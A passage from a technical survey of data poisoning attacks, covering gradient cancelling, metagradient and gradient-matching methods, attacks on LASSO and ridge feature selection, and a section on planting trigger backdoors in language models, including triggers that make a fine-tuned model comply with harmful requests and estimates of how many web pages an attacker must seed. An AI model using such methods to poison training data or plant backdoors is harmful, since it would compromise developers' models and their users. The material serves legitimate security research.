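A year later, the same authors' *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared TGDA with an attacker who overwrites a model's parameters directly. TGDA had changed the MNIST convolutional network's parameters by 74% of their overall size and reduced its accuracy by 1.11 points. Overwriting them with a 50% change in a well-chosen direction reduced accuracy by 24.78 points. Much less accurate models therefore existed close to the clean one, and Lu and colleagues asked whether any poisoned dataset could lead training to them.

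They call a set of parameters $w$ reachable if the gradients of some set of poisoned points cancel those of the clean data:

$$\bar g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\,\bar g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0.$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{clean}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average loss gradients over the clean and poisoned points, and $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. This is the learner's optimality condition again, except that the attacker fixes the parameters and looks for the data.

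For logistic regression, the condition implies a minimum budget. Let $t = y\,w^\top x$ be the score of an example, which is positive if the target model classifies it correctly. Multiplying the example's gradient by $w$ gives $-t/(1+e^t)$, which is never below about −0.278. A poisoned point can therefore contribute only a limited amount in the direction the attacker needs, and the target is out of reach unless

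$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{w^\top \bar g_{\text{clean}}(w)}{0.278}.$$

If the numerator is negative, no minimum applies. Least-squares regression has no minimum budget when features and target values are unlimited, because a single point's contribution can then be as large as the attacker likes.

Suppose a logistic regression has one feature and no offset, with all positive examples at 1 and all negative ones at −1. A weight of −1 misclassifies everything. The average clean gradient there is −0.731, so the threshold $\tau$ is about 2.6, meaning that the attacker needs about 2.6 poisoned points for every clean one. A weight of −0.1 also misclassifies everything, but its threshold is only 0.19. To reach the target with that few points, the attacker must place mislabelled points about 12.8 from zero. If no feature may exceed 1 in size, the same target requires 1.1 poisoned points per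 clean one. The threshold assumes an unlimited feasible set, so a real attacker may need many more points than $\tau$ implies.

Lu and colleagues turned the condition into an attack called gradient cancelling. They obtained a bad target by overwriting parameters, then moved the poisoned points to make the sum of the two gradients as short as possible. The target stays fixed, so the attack needs no retraining until the final test. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with 3% poisoning. For the last column, Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean data.

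| Model and data | TGDA | Gradient cancelling | Gradient cancelling, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.79 | 11.28 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | – |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | – |

Lu and colleagues concluded that earlier attacks were under-optimised. But about half the damage on MNIST came from pixel values outside the normal range, which a system that checks its inputs would reject.

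The targets in these experiments had thresholds between about 1 and 2.5 poisoned points per clean point, so a 3% budget could not reach any of them. Attacks that fell short of their target still did harm, and those with larger budgets came close to the target. For the MNIST convolutional network, the target had a threshold of 0.98 and an accuracy 24.78 percentage points below the clean model's. Retraining with one poisoned image per clean image lowered accuracy by 23.80 percentage points.

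The threshold is a weaker guarantee for networks than for two-class logistic regression. With ten classes, the bound Lu and colleagues proved is about a quarter of the value given by the two-class formula. They used that formula instead because it predicted the experiments better. For networks, meeting the bound is necessary but may not be sufficient. A zero gradient also does not ensure that training from random weights will reach the target. A high threshold rules out only one bad model, so it does not limit the total loss of accuracy.

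### Differentiating through full-scale training

Back-gradient optimisation had the right objective for a network whose training stops before convergence, but long training runs were hard to reverse or store. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solved this problem with nested checkpointing in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. A metagradient is the derivative of a training outcome with respect to any part of the training set-up. If that part is the poisoned data and the outcome is the validation loss, the metagradient is the attack gradient.

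Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, divides training into $k$ segments and saves the learner's state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, saving $k$ states within it, and keeps subdividing until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. After differentiating backwards through those, it deletes them and moves to the stretch before. For 1,000 steps and $k = 10$, about 30 states are in memory at once, and the replays add roughly three training runs to the original one. Like simple checkpointing, REPLAY gives the exact gradient. Engstrom's team rejected Maclaurin's reversible training as too restrictive and numerically fragile.

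For standard training procedures, exact gradients were often infinite and generally gave no useful direction, because tiny changes in the data led to erratic changes in the final model. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for training procedures that respond more smoothly. They tested each procedure by training three models: one on the original data, one after a small random change to the images, and one after twice that change. A procedure counted as smooth if the first and second halves of the change moved most parameters in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, widening the network, normalising activations before each non-linear step and scaling down the final output all made the procedure smoother, with little loss of accuracy.

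The poisoning experiment used 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, of which the attacker could replace 1,000 (2.5%). The attacker could alter both labels and pixels, as long as pixel values stayed in the valid range. At each step, the attacker trained a new model from random weights on freshly shuffled data, used REPLAY to compute the metagradient on a batch of validation images, and moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the metagradient's sign.

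Test accuracy fell from about 92% to 78%. A single-layer network trained on clean data reaches 83%, so the attack removed more accuracy than a deep network adds. When Engstrom and colleagues ran gradient cancelling restricted to valid pixel values, accuracy fell by less than one point. They attribute the difference from Lu's much larger figure to this restriction.

Engstrom and colleagues made the poisoned images for a smooth training procedure, which a real victim has no reason to use. They therefore also added the images to the training set of an ordinary version of the model, whose accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the damage carried over, although the attacker still knew the training data and nearly all of the training procedure.

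This is the best evidence that the network's resistance in 2017 came largely from weak optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues describe the improvement over earlier attacks as an order of magnitude, but that figure relies on their rerun of gradient cancelling. TGDA had already lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points with 3% poisoning, about two-fifths of the new drop, without changing the labels. This comparison is loose because the training procedures differed. Although REPLAY can compute metagradients for models with billions of parameters, the poisoning result covers only CIFAR-10. Each metagradient also takes considerably more compute than one training run, and the steps of the attack must run in sequence.

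### Cheaper curvature for the implicit method

The alternative to differentiating through training is to approximate the Hessian well enough for the implicit formula to work on networks. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) does this with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), a technique from neural network training. A hypergradient is the derivative of the outer objective in a bilevel problem, which here is the attack gradient.

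KFAC treats each layer separately and ignores interactions between layers. For a layer with $d_2$ inputs and $d_1$ outputs, it computes a $d_2 \times d_2$ matrix $A$ that records how the inputs vary together, and a $d_1 \times d_1$ matrix $B$ that does the same for the loss gradients at the outputs. If $V$ is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the layer's weights, arranged as a matrix, the solution of the linear system is approximately

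$$B^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}.$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $A$ and $B$ together have two million entries, compared with a trillion in the exact Hessian. Adding a small constant to their diagonals keeps both matrices invertible.

Liao and colleagues substituted KFAC for the Hessian in TGDA and repeated the attack with 3% poisoning, averaging over five runs.

| Model and data | Drop with Hessian (points) | Hours | Drop with KFAC (points) | Hours |
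|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 | 0.7 | 5.40 | 0.4 |
| Multilayer network, MNIST | 1.48 | 7.3 | 3.99 | 3.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 | 21.5 | 3.44 | 6.2 |

An approximation to the Hessian can give a stronger attack than the Hessian itself because a practical attack stops conjugate gradients after a few rounds, when the answer can still be poor if the curvature varies greatly between directions. In a linear regression with 500 weights and 100 examples, ten rounds left a relative error of 7.8%, against 0.8% for KFAC. That test favours KFAC, which represents the Hessian of a linear regression exactly. Liao and colleagues did not compare their attack with gradient cancelling or metagradient descent.

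They interpret the smaller drops in accuracy for networks as a sign that complex models are less vulnerable, but on MNIST the multilayer network's error grew by a larger factor. The attack tripled it from 2.0% to 6.0%, while logistic regression's error rose by a factor of 1.7, from 7.7% to 13.1%. The network remained the better classifier, but its relative advantage shrank.

### Avoiding the bilevel problem

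Instead of predicting the outcome of training, some attackers optimise something easier. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching, which targets one chosen image. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a dog. The attacker slightly alters real dog pictures so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the otter with the label "dog" would. A person checking the labels would notice a mislabelled otter, but the altered dog pictures are correctly labelled.

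The method takes one network trained on clean data and holds its weights fixed. It then adjusts the dog pictures to maximise

$$\frac{g_{\text{target}}^\top\, g_{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g_{\text{target}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{poison}}\rVert},$$

where $g_{\text{target}}$ is the loss gradient for the otter labelled "dog" and $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the summed gradient for the altered pictures with their correct labels. Matching only the direction avoids the problem that gradients change greatly in size during training. Random shifts, crops and flips during the optimisation make the changes survive the same operations in the victim's training.

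Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching to successfully attack ResNet-34 on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, by altering 0.1% of the training images. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the victim network trained from random weights. MetaPoison, a bilevel attack by Huang and colleagues from the same year, needed computation equivalent to 8,893 passes through the training data to attack a network on the much smaller CIFAR-10. Gradient matching needs one trained network and an optimisation that takes about as long as a single pass.

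In exchange, the attacker loses any guarantee about how the trained model will behave. Geiping and colleagues prove that training lowers the loss on the mislabelled target if the gradients stay sufficiently aligned and the steps are small, but the attack aligns them at only one setting of the weights. The attacker also has to choose the target image in advance and, in the main experiments, know the network's architecture.

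MetaPoison and gradient matching did less well when researchers used them to reduce overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 3% poisoning, MetaPoison lowered accuracy by 2.05 percentage points. Gradient matching lowered it by 6.01 points, slightly more than TGDA but less than half as much as unclipped gradient cancelling in the same tests.

For linear classifiers, the density-based method of Cinà and colleagues, known as beta poisoning, avoids the bilevel problem in another way. The attacker moves the poisoned point $x_p$ to maximise a density score, which is an average over real examples $x$ of one class,

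$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x\rVert^2}{h}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of examples and $h$ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. Writing the point as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples, $x_p = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, means that the attacker adjusts one coefficient per example instead of every pixel.

The optimum of this score can lie far from the optimum of the bilevel problem. In a two-feature example, the bilevel optimum is at a corner of the feasible set, while beta poisoning puts its points in the middle of a class. Beta poisoning works because a linear classifier cannot curve its boundary around a cluster of mislabelled points. The attacker must also control the labels.

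Cinà and colleagues tested the attack only on linear models, and neural networks would probably resist it. In one test in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the attacker added as many wrongly labelled images as there were clean ones. A three-layer network lost 0.1 points of accuracy and a convolutional network lost 0.07.

### Planting triggers in language models

Developers train language models mainly on text collected from the public web. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears.

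Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred randomly chosen tokens (words or word fragments). Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. They judged the backdoor by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

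The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the requests contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

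This is probably because ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the effect of the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. Attacks on overall accuracy lack this advantage. Under Lu and colleagues' reachability condition, the number of poisoned points needed for a given target grows in proportion to the amount of clean data.

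In a separate experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Training the model for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed into training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling exponents that differ between regimes, so the number of poisoned documents an attack needs, which is nearly constant up to 13 billion parameters, may not stay so for larger models or other behaviours.

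Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the fine-tuning that developers apply before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows a more complex backdoor, meant for models that act as agents, through supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning. The model had 4 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts.

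| Poisoned share of the training text | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.01% (50,000 documents) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

At the highest share, the backdoor appeared only after fine-tuning and then largely persisted, though it worked in only 4% of single attempts. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, it hardly worked. Each row comes from one training run, so the small differences between the lower two rows mean little.

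An attacker must also get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of passing through collection and filtering into a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting. Placing 50,000 documents at the 0.13% rate would take about 38 million pages.

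## Poisoning LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net

An attacker can also poison feature selection, the step that decides which features a model uses. Security data often have hundreds or thousands of features, such as counts of each kind of object in a PDF file or each word in an email, and many are irrelevant to whether the file or message is malicious. Keeping only the useful ones reduces overfitting, saves computation and makes the model's decisions easier to interpret. In medicine, the selected features may be the main result, such as a short list of genes linked to a disease. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, imagine a drug company that poisons a study so that an irrelevant feature seems to contribute to a disease, then uses the result to advertise a medicine.

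Xiao and colleagues distinguish two main aims for such an attacker. An availability attack makes the system select features that cause as many classification errors as possible. An integrity attack changes the selection only slightly, to make later evasion easier. For example, a spammer might try to stop a filter from selecting the words most common in the spammer's emails. The 2015 experiments tested only availability attacks.

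### A filter with two features

The simplest selection methods, known as filters, score each feature separately before training a model. For example, a filter might multiply a feature by the label (+1 or −1), average the product over the training set, and keep the feature if the average exceeds 0.1. If the first feature scores 0.30 over 20 training examples and the second scores 0.08, the filter keeps only the first.

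An attacker now adds five points, each with features (−1, 1) and label 1. The new scores are

$$\frac{20 \times 0.30 - 5}{25} = 0.04, \qquad \frac{20 \times 0.08 + 5}{25} = 0.264,$$

and the filter keeps only the second feature. A single point would have been enough to bring the second feature in, with a score of 0.124. Pushing the first one out takes four points. The number of points needed depends on how far a feature's score is from the threshold.

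This attack needs no search, because the filter scores each feature independently, much as SpamBayes scored words. Xiao and colleagues attacked embedded methods, which select features while fitting a linear model, so the weight of each feature depends on all the others.

### Three penalties

LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), ridge regression and the elastic net all fit $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ with the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. To use them as classifiers, developers take the sign of $f(x)$ as the predicted label. The methods differ only in the penalty $\Omega(w)$, which the constant $\lambda$ multiplies:

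| Method | Penalty |
|---|---|
| LASSO | $\sum_k \lvert w_k\rvert$ |
| Ridge regression | $\tfrac12\sum_k w_k^2$ |
| Elastic net | $\rho\sum_k \lvert w_k\rvert + (1-\rho)\,\tfrac12\sum_k w_k^2$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1 |

A penalty on the number of non-zero weights would match the goal of selection more directly, but it would make the problem NP-hard. LASSO instead penalises the sum of absolute values, which is the closest convex substitute. Moving a weight away from zero adds $\lambda$ per unit to the penalty term, so LASSO moves it only if the loss falls faster than that. Many weights therefore stay at exactly zero, and LASSO drops those features. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so ridge regression shrinks weights but rarely removes any. To select $k$ features with ridge regression, a developer keeps the $k$ features with the largest absolute weights.

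The filter example shows the difference. Assume that the two features are uncorrelated in the clean data, that each has a mean square of 1, and that the model has no offset. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the three methods give these weights for the first and second feature:

| Method | Clean data | With the five poisoned points |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.200 and 0 | 0 and 0.164 |
| Ridge regression | 0.273 and 0.073 | 0.083 and 0.255 |
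| Elastic net | 0.238 and 0.029 | 0.030 and 0.210 |

LASSO makes the same choices as the filter, before and after the attack. Ridge regression and the elastic net keep both features, but the attack reverses the features' rankings there too.

### The attack gradient

Xiao and colleagues' attacker places a poisoned point $x_c$ to maximise

$$\mathcal{W} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(\hat y_j, f(\hat x_j)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

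where the $m$ examples are the attacker's own clean data and $f$ is the model trained on those data plus the poisoned point. The sum leaves out the poisoned point because it will not appear in the test data. With perfect knowledge, the $m$ examples are the real training set, so this attack uses no separate validation data. The objective also includes the learner's penalty, so the attacker can increase it by making the weights larger as well as by making the predictions worse.

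The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{W}}{\partial x_c} = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(\hat x_j)-\hat y_j\big)\left(\hat x_j^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\right) + \lambda\, r\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c},$$

where $r$ is the slope of the penalty. For ridge regression, $r$ is simply $w$. For LASSO, $r_k$ is +1 if $w_k$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. At $w_k = 0$ the penalty has a kink, and any value between −1 and 1 is a valid slope, or subgradient. Trying different values for every zero weight would take far too long.

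The optimality conditions solve this problem. With $n$ training examples, including the poisoned one, they are

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i + \lambda\, r^\top = 0, \qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big) = 0.$$

After training, $r$ is the only unknown in the first equation, so the attacker can calculate it. In the clean two-feature example, $r_2 = 0.08/0.1 = 0.8$, so the second feature has 80% of the pull needed to move its weight away from zero.

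Differentiating both conditions with respect to $x_c$, as in the general implicit method, gives a linear system for the unknown derivatives:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Sigma + \lambda v & \mu\\ \mu^\top & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c\\ \partial b/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix} = -\frac1n\begin{bmatrix}x_c w^\top + (f(x_c)-y_c)\,I\\ w^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training examples, $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $v$ is zero for LASSO, $I$ for ridge regression and $(1-\rho)I$ for the elastic net. With 114 features, the system has 115 rows, so solving it takes little time.

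The attacker then follows the gradient one poisoned point at a time, as in the attack on support vector machines. That attack took small steps of constant length, whereas Xiao and colleagues choose the length with a line search. They project $x_c + \partial\mathcal{W}/\partial x_c$ onto the feasible set and let $d$ be the step from $x_c$ to the projected point. They try the full step $d$, then $\beta d$, $\beta^2 d$ and so on, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, until the objective improves enough.

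A sign error in the published pseudocode makes the line search accept a step when $\mathcal{W}$ decreases, although the attack is meant to maximise $\mathcal{W}$.

Many security features are whole numbers, such as the count of a keyword, and a gradient step would give them fractional values. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attacker instead take the features with the largest gradients, change them one at a time in the direction the gradient indicates, and keep the change that gives the highest $\mathcal{W}$. Each candidate change requires retraining the model, and the search can miss combinations of changes that work only together. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) treats categories as binary variables within the bilevel problem, and its heuristic produced stronger attacks than earlier methods. Costa and colleagues point out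 that the best attack without the restriction to whole numbers gives an upper bound on what a realisable attack can achieve.

### Why the LASSO derivative is only local

For LASSO, the linear system treats $r$ as constant. This is correct for a selected feature, whose $r_k$ stays at +1 or −1 as its weight changes, but not for an unselected feature, whose $r_k$ changes while its weight stays at zero. The correct derivative is therefore zero for unselected features and comes from a smaller system containing only the selected ones. *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization* (2020) uses this smaller system to save computation when tuning $\lambda$.

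The system that Xiao and colleagues published has a row for every feature, selected or not. In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker slightly raises the second value of one of the five poisoned points. The full system gives rates of change of 0.012 and 0.029 for the two weights. The smaller system gives 0 and 0.027, and retraining the model confirms the smaller system's values. A correct line search limits the effect of this error on the attack, because it rejects steps that don't increase the attacker's objective, but the attacker may still waste some computation.

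Even the correct derivative holds only while the set of selected features stays the same. *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization* (2026) gives conditions under which small changes leave the set and the signs of the weights unchanged. Every unselected feature must have $r_k$ strictly between −1 and 1, and the loss must curve upwards in every direction that involves only selected features. Larger changes can alter the set. If the attacker raises the first value of one of the five points from −1, the weight of the first feature stays at zero until the value reaches about −0.19, and then begins to grow. At such a threshold there is no single derivative, and *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (2021) uses a set of possible values instead.

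Gradient ascent is awkward for an attacker who wants to change which features LASSO selects. The derivative of an unselected feature's weight is zero however close the feature is to being selected, so the gradient doesn't show which features are close, and the selection changes only when a step happens to cross a threshold. The elastic net's weights are also non-differentiable at such thresholds, while ridge regression has no such thresholds. *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (2020) reformulates the LASSO problem so that its attack does not need differentiable optimality conditions.

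### The PDF malware experiment

PDF files can carry JavaScript, Flash and executable code, which makes them useful to malware authors. Keywords in the file mark the type of each embedded object, and some detectors count these keywords without examining the objects' contents. Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious PDFs and 5,951 harmless ones. They took 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files in chronological order and used the count of each keyword as a feature.

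To limit the feasible set, they capped the counts at 20 and divided them by 20 so that every feature lay between 0 and 1. The cap did not reduce accuracy on clean data.

The rest of the files supplied five random pairs of training and test sets, with 300 files in each training set and 5,000 in each test set. Another five sets of 300 served as surrogate data for attackers with limited knowledge. The attackers added up to 75 points, or 20% of the enlarged training set. The results are averages over the five runs.

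Without poisoning, all three methods had very low error rates. At 20% poisoning, LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to 20%, or from about 100 mistakes to about 1,000 on 5,000 test files. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. Random label flips did much less damage to all three methods.

How realistic such points are depends on the feasible set. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, repeated the LASSO attack on artificial data with two features. One poisoned point among 50 clean ones reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%, but it lay on the edge of the feasible set, far from the real data. When the point had to be close enough to real data to pass a distance check, accuracy fell only to about 94%. They also attacked LASSO on three real datasets, each time hiding two poisoned points among 40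 genuine examples, and three standard outlier detectors ranked the poisoned points as the most suspicious in every case. Xiao and colleagues did not use an outlier detector, so their results might overstate the damage to a system that screens its training files.

### Measuring the change in selection

Error rates do not show how much the selected features have changed. Counting the features that two selections have in common is not enough either, because two random selections also overlap. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction for chance. For two sets of $k$ features out of $d$, with $r$ features in common (here $r$ is a count, not the slope of the penalty), the index is

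$$I = \frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d} = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

The term $k^2/d$ is the average overlap of two random selections, because each of the $k$ features in the second set has a $k/d$ chance of being in the first. Identical sets score 1, and random sets score about 0. Sets that overlap less than expected by chance score below 0, but the index reaches −1 only if each set contains half of all the features and they have none in common.

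Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 features with the largest weights before and after poisoning. Random sets of 30 out of 114 features share $900/114 \approx 7.9$ on average. If the two selections share eight features, the index is

$$\frac{8 \times 114 - 900}{30 \times 84} = \frac{12}{2520} \approx 0.005.$$

Sharing 19 features would give 0.50, and sharing none −0.36. Another comparison used the top 50 features, for which even an overlap of 22 is no better than chance.

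The index dropped quickly to around zero for LASSO and the elastic net, while ridge regression was more robust. With less than 5% poisoning, or at most 15 added points, the features LASSO selected were almost random relative to its original selection.

The experiment shows that the attacker can disrupt feature selection, but not that the attacker can control it almost arbitrarily, as Xiao and colleagues conclude. They did not test whether an attacker can force the model to use particular features. The index also counts replacing a keyword with a near-duplicate as a full change, even though the classifier might work just as well. If LASSO keeps fewer than 30 features, zero-weight features fill the rest of the top 30 in an arbitrary order, which can lower the index even when the features that matter are unchanged.

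### Attackers who cannot see the training data

Attacks computed on surrogate data worked about as well as attacks computed on the real training set, so hiding the training data would not have protected this detector from an attacker who could collect similar files. But the attacker using surrogate data knew the feature set and the selection algorithm, and had as many files as the learner, drawn from the same sources.

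Deng and colleagues proved that seeing the training data can greatly help an attacker of LASSO. They compared an attacker who sees the training set with one who knows only the distribution it came from, and gave both the same number of bounded poisoned points. They showed that, for any such number, there are problems in which the first attacker has, say, at least a 99% chance of changing which features LASSO selects, while no attacker who knows only the distribution has more than a 1% chance.

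The proof relies on chance correlations. In Deng and colleagues' version of LASSO, an unselected feature enters the model when the sum of its products with the residuals (the true values minus the predicted ones) exceeds $\lambda$. A poisoned point with a 1 for that feature, zeros elsewhere and a target value of 1 adds 1 to this sum. If $\lambda$ is 50, a feature whose sum is already 45 needs six such points, while one whose sum is 5 needs 46. Among a very large number of irrelevant features, a few will come close to the threshold by chance, but which ones depends on the sample. An attacker who sees the sample can identify them, while one who doesn't has to guess.

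Experiments with 300 examples and 500,000 artificial features confirmed the gap. In two medical datasets with fewer than 200 patients and thousands of genes each, even an attacker who saw half the data could not identify the easiest feature to add. On MNIST, which is less noisy, the number of poisoned points needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

These results are compatible with the PDF experiment. The PDF detector had 300 examples for only 114 features, so two samples from the same sources probably gave similar models. The goals also differed. Xiao's attackers wanted to increase the error in any way, whereas Deng's wanted to add one irrelevant feature with as few points as possible. Surrogate data may work poorly when features greatly outnumber examples, as they do in genetics.

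### Does sparsity make a model easier to poison?

Xiao and colleagues argue that sparsity, meaning that most of a model's weights are zero, makes a learner more vulnerable to poisoning. LASSO keeps few features, which reduces the random variation between models trained on different samples but increases systematic error. Poisoning adds more systematic error, so they expect it to do more harm to a learner that relies on a few features. They also suggest, without testing it, that their results may arise because ridge regression keeps more features and spreads the weight more evenly among them, which would limit the influence of each training point.

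Their argument has to deal with earlier claims that LASSO is robust. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\delta_k\rVert\le c}\;\lVert y - (X+\Delta)w\rVert \;=\; \min_w\;\lVert y - Xw\rVert + c\sum_k\lvert w_k\rvert.$$

Each row of $X$ is an example, each column is a feature, and $y$ holds the target values. An adversary may disturb column $k$ by any $\delta_k$ of length up to $c$, and $\Delta$ collects these disturbances. The right-hand side is LASSO except that the error is not squared, which only changes the value of $\lambda$ that corresponds to a given $c$.

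Xiao and colleagues reply that this kind of robustness covers only non-adversarial noise, but the theorem allows the worst possible disturbance, including a malicious one. It does not cover poisoning because the disturbance changes the features of existing examples by a limited amount, while a poisoner adds new examples with labels of their own. The theorem also limits the size of the training error and does not guarantee that the same features will be selected. It gives no reason to prefer LASSO to ridge regression, because the same argument with a limit on the total disturbance across all columns leads to a penalty on the length of $w$.

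A later theorem supports the argument about sparsity more directly. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes its output. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) showed in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that a sparse algorithm cannot be stable. LASSO is therefore unstable, while regression with a squared penalty is known to be stable.

Duplicate features show how this can happen. Suppose two features are identical in 1,000 clean examples, each with a mean square of 1 and a score of 0.30, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. LASSO gives the pair a total weight of 0.20, which can be divided between them in any way. Adding one point with features (1, 0) and label 1 shifts all the weight to the first feature. Ridge regression gives each copy a weight of 0.143, and the added point changes these weights only to 0.147 and 0.139. But the change in LASSO's selection hardly affects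 its predictions on ordinary inputs, because the two features are still equal there. Instability can therefore explain a low stability index without explaining a high error rate.

This fits the PDF results fairly well, since ridge regression's features were clearly more stable but its error was only slightly lower. However, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of sparsity, because the three methods had different values of $\lambda$ and kept different numbers of features, and Xiao and colleagues did not compare sparse and dense models of otherwise equal strength.

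*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* points to another weakness in the attacks of 2015, which assume that $\lambda$ stays the same however many poisoned points arrive. The paper tested logistic regression with either the LASSO or the ridge penalty on three pairs of image classes, such as the digits 0 and 8. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the 5,000 training images. When $\lambda$ was chosen on clean data and then fixed, as in 2015, the error rose sharply under attack. When the learner could adjust $\lambda$ using a small set of trusted images, it chose stronger regularisation as poisoning increased, and the error rose only moderately, even though the attacker knew the trusted images and took the adjustment into account.

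The two penalties reduced the error by similar amounts, which suggests that the strength of the penalty matters more for accuracy than its type. Poisoning made feature selection less stable with both, but at high values of $\lambda$ the squared penalty kept it more stable than the other did, in line with Xiao's results for ridge regression. Very strong regularisation also raised the error on clean data, so a developer cannot simply set $\lambda$ high in advance. Choosing $\lambda$ by ordinary cross-validation does not solve the problem either, because this repeatedly splits the training set into parts for fitting and parts for checking, and poisoned points end up in both.

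## Other feature selectors and robust selection

Filters often score a feature by its mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. For a feature $F$ and a label $Y$,

$$I(F;Y) = H(F) + H(Y) - H(F,Y), \qquad H(F) = -\sum_f P(f)\log_2 P(f).$$

Here $P(f)$ is the share of examples in which the feature has the value $f$. The entropy $H$ has the same form for the label and for the feature-label pair. Mutual information is zero if the feature and the label are independent, and 1 bit if there are two equally common classes and a yes-or-no feature always matches the label.

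The simplest selector of this type, mutual information maximisation (MIM), keeps the features with the highest scores, even if they all carry the same information. Minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR) begins with the highest-scoring feature and then adds features one at a time. At each step it picks the feature with the highest value of

$$J(F) = I(F;Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G\in S} I(F;G),$$

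where $S$ is the set of features already selected. Suppose three features share 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20 bits with the label. The second also shares 0.40 bits with the first, while the third shares only 0.05 bits with it. MIM keeps the first two. After choosing the first, mRMR scores the second at 0.05 and the third at 0.15, so it adds the third.

### Promoting a fake best feature

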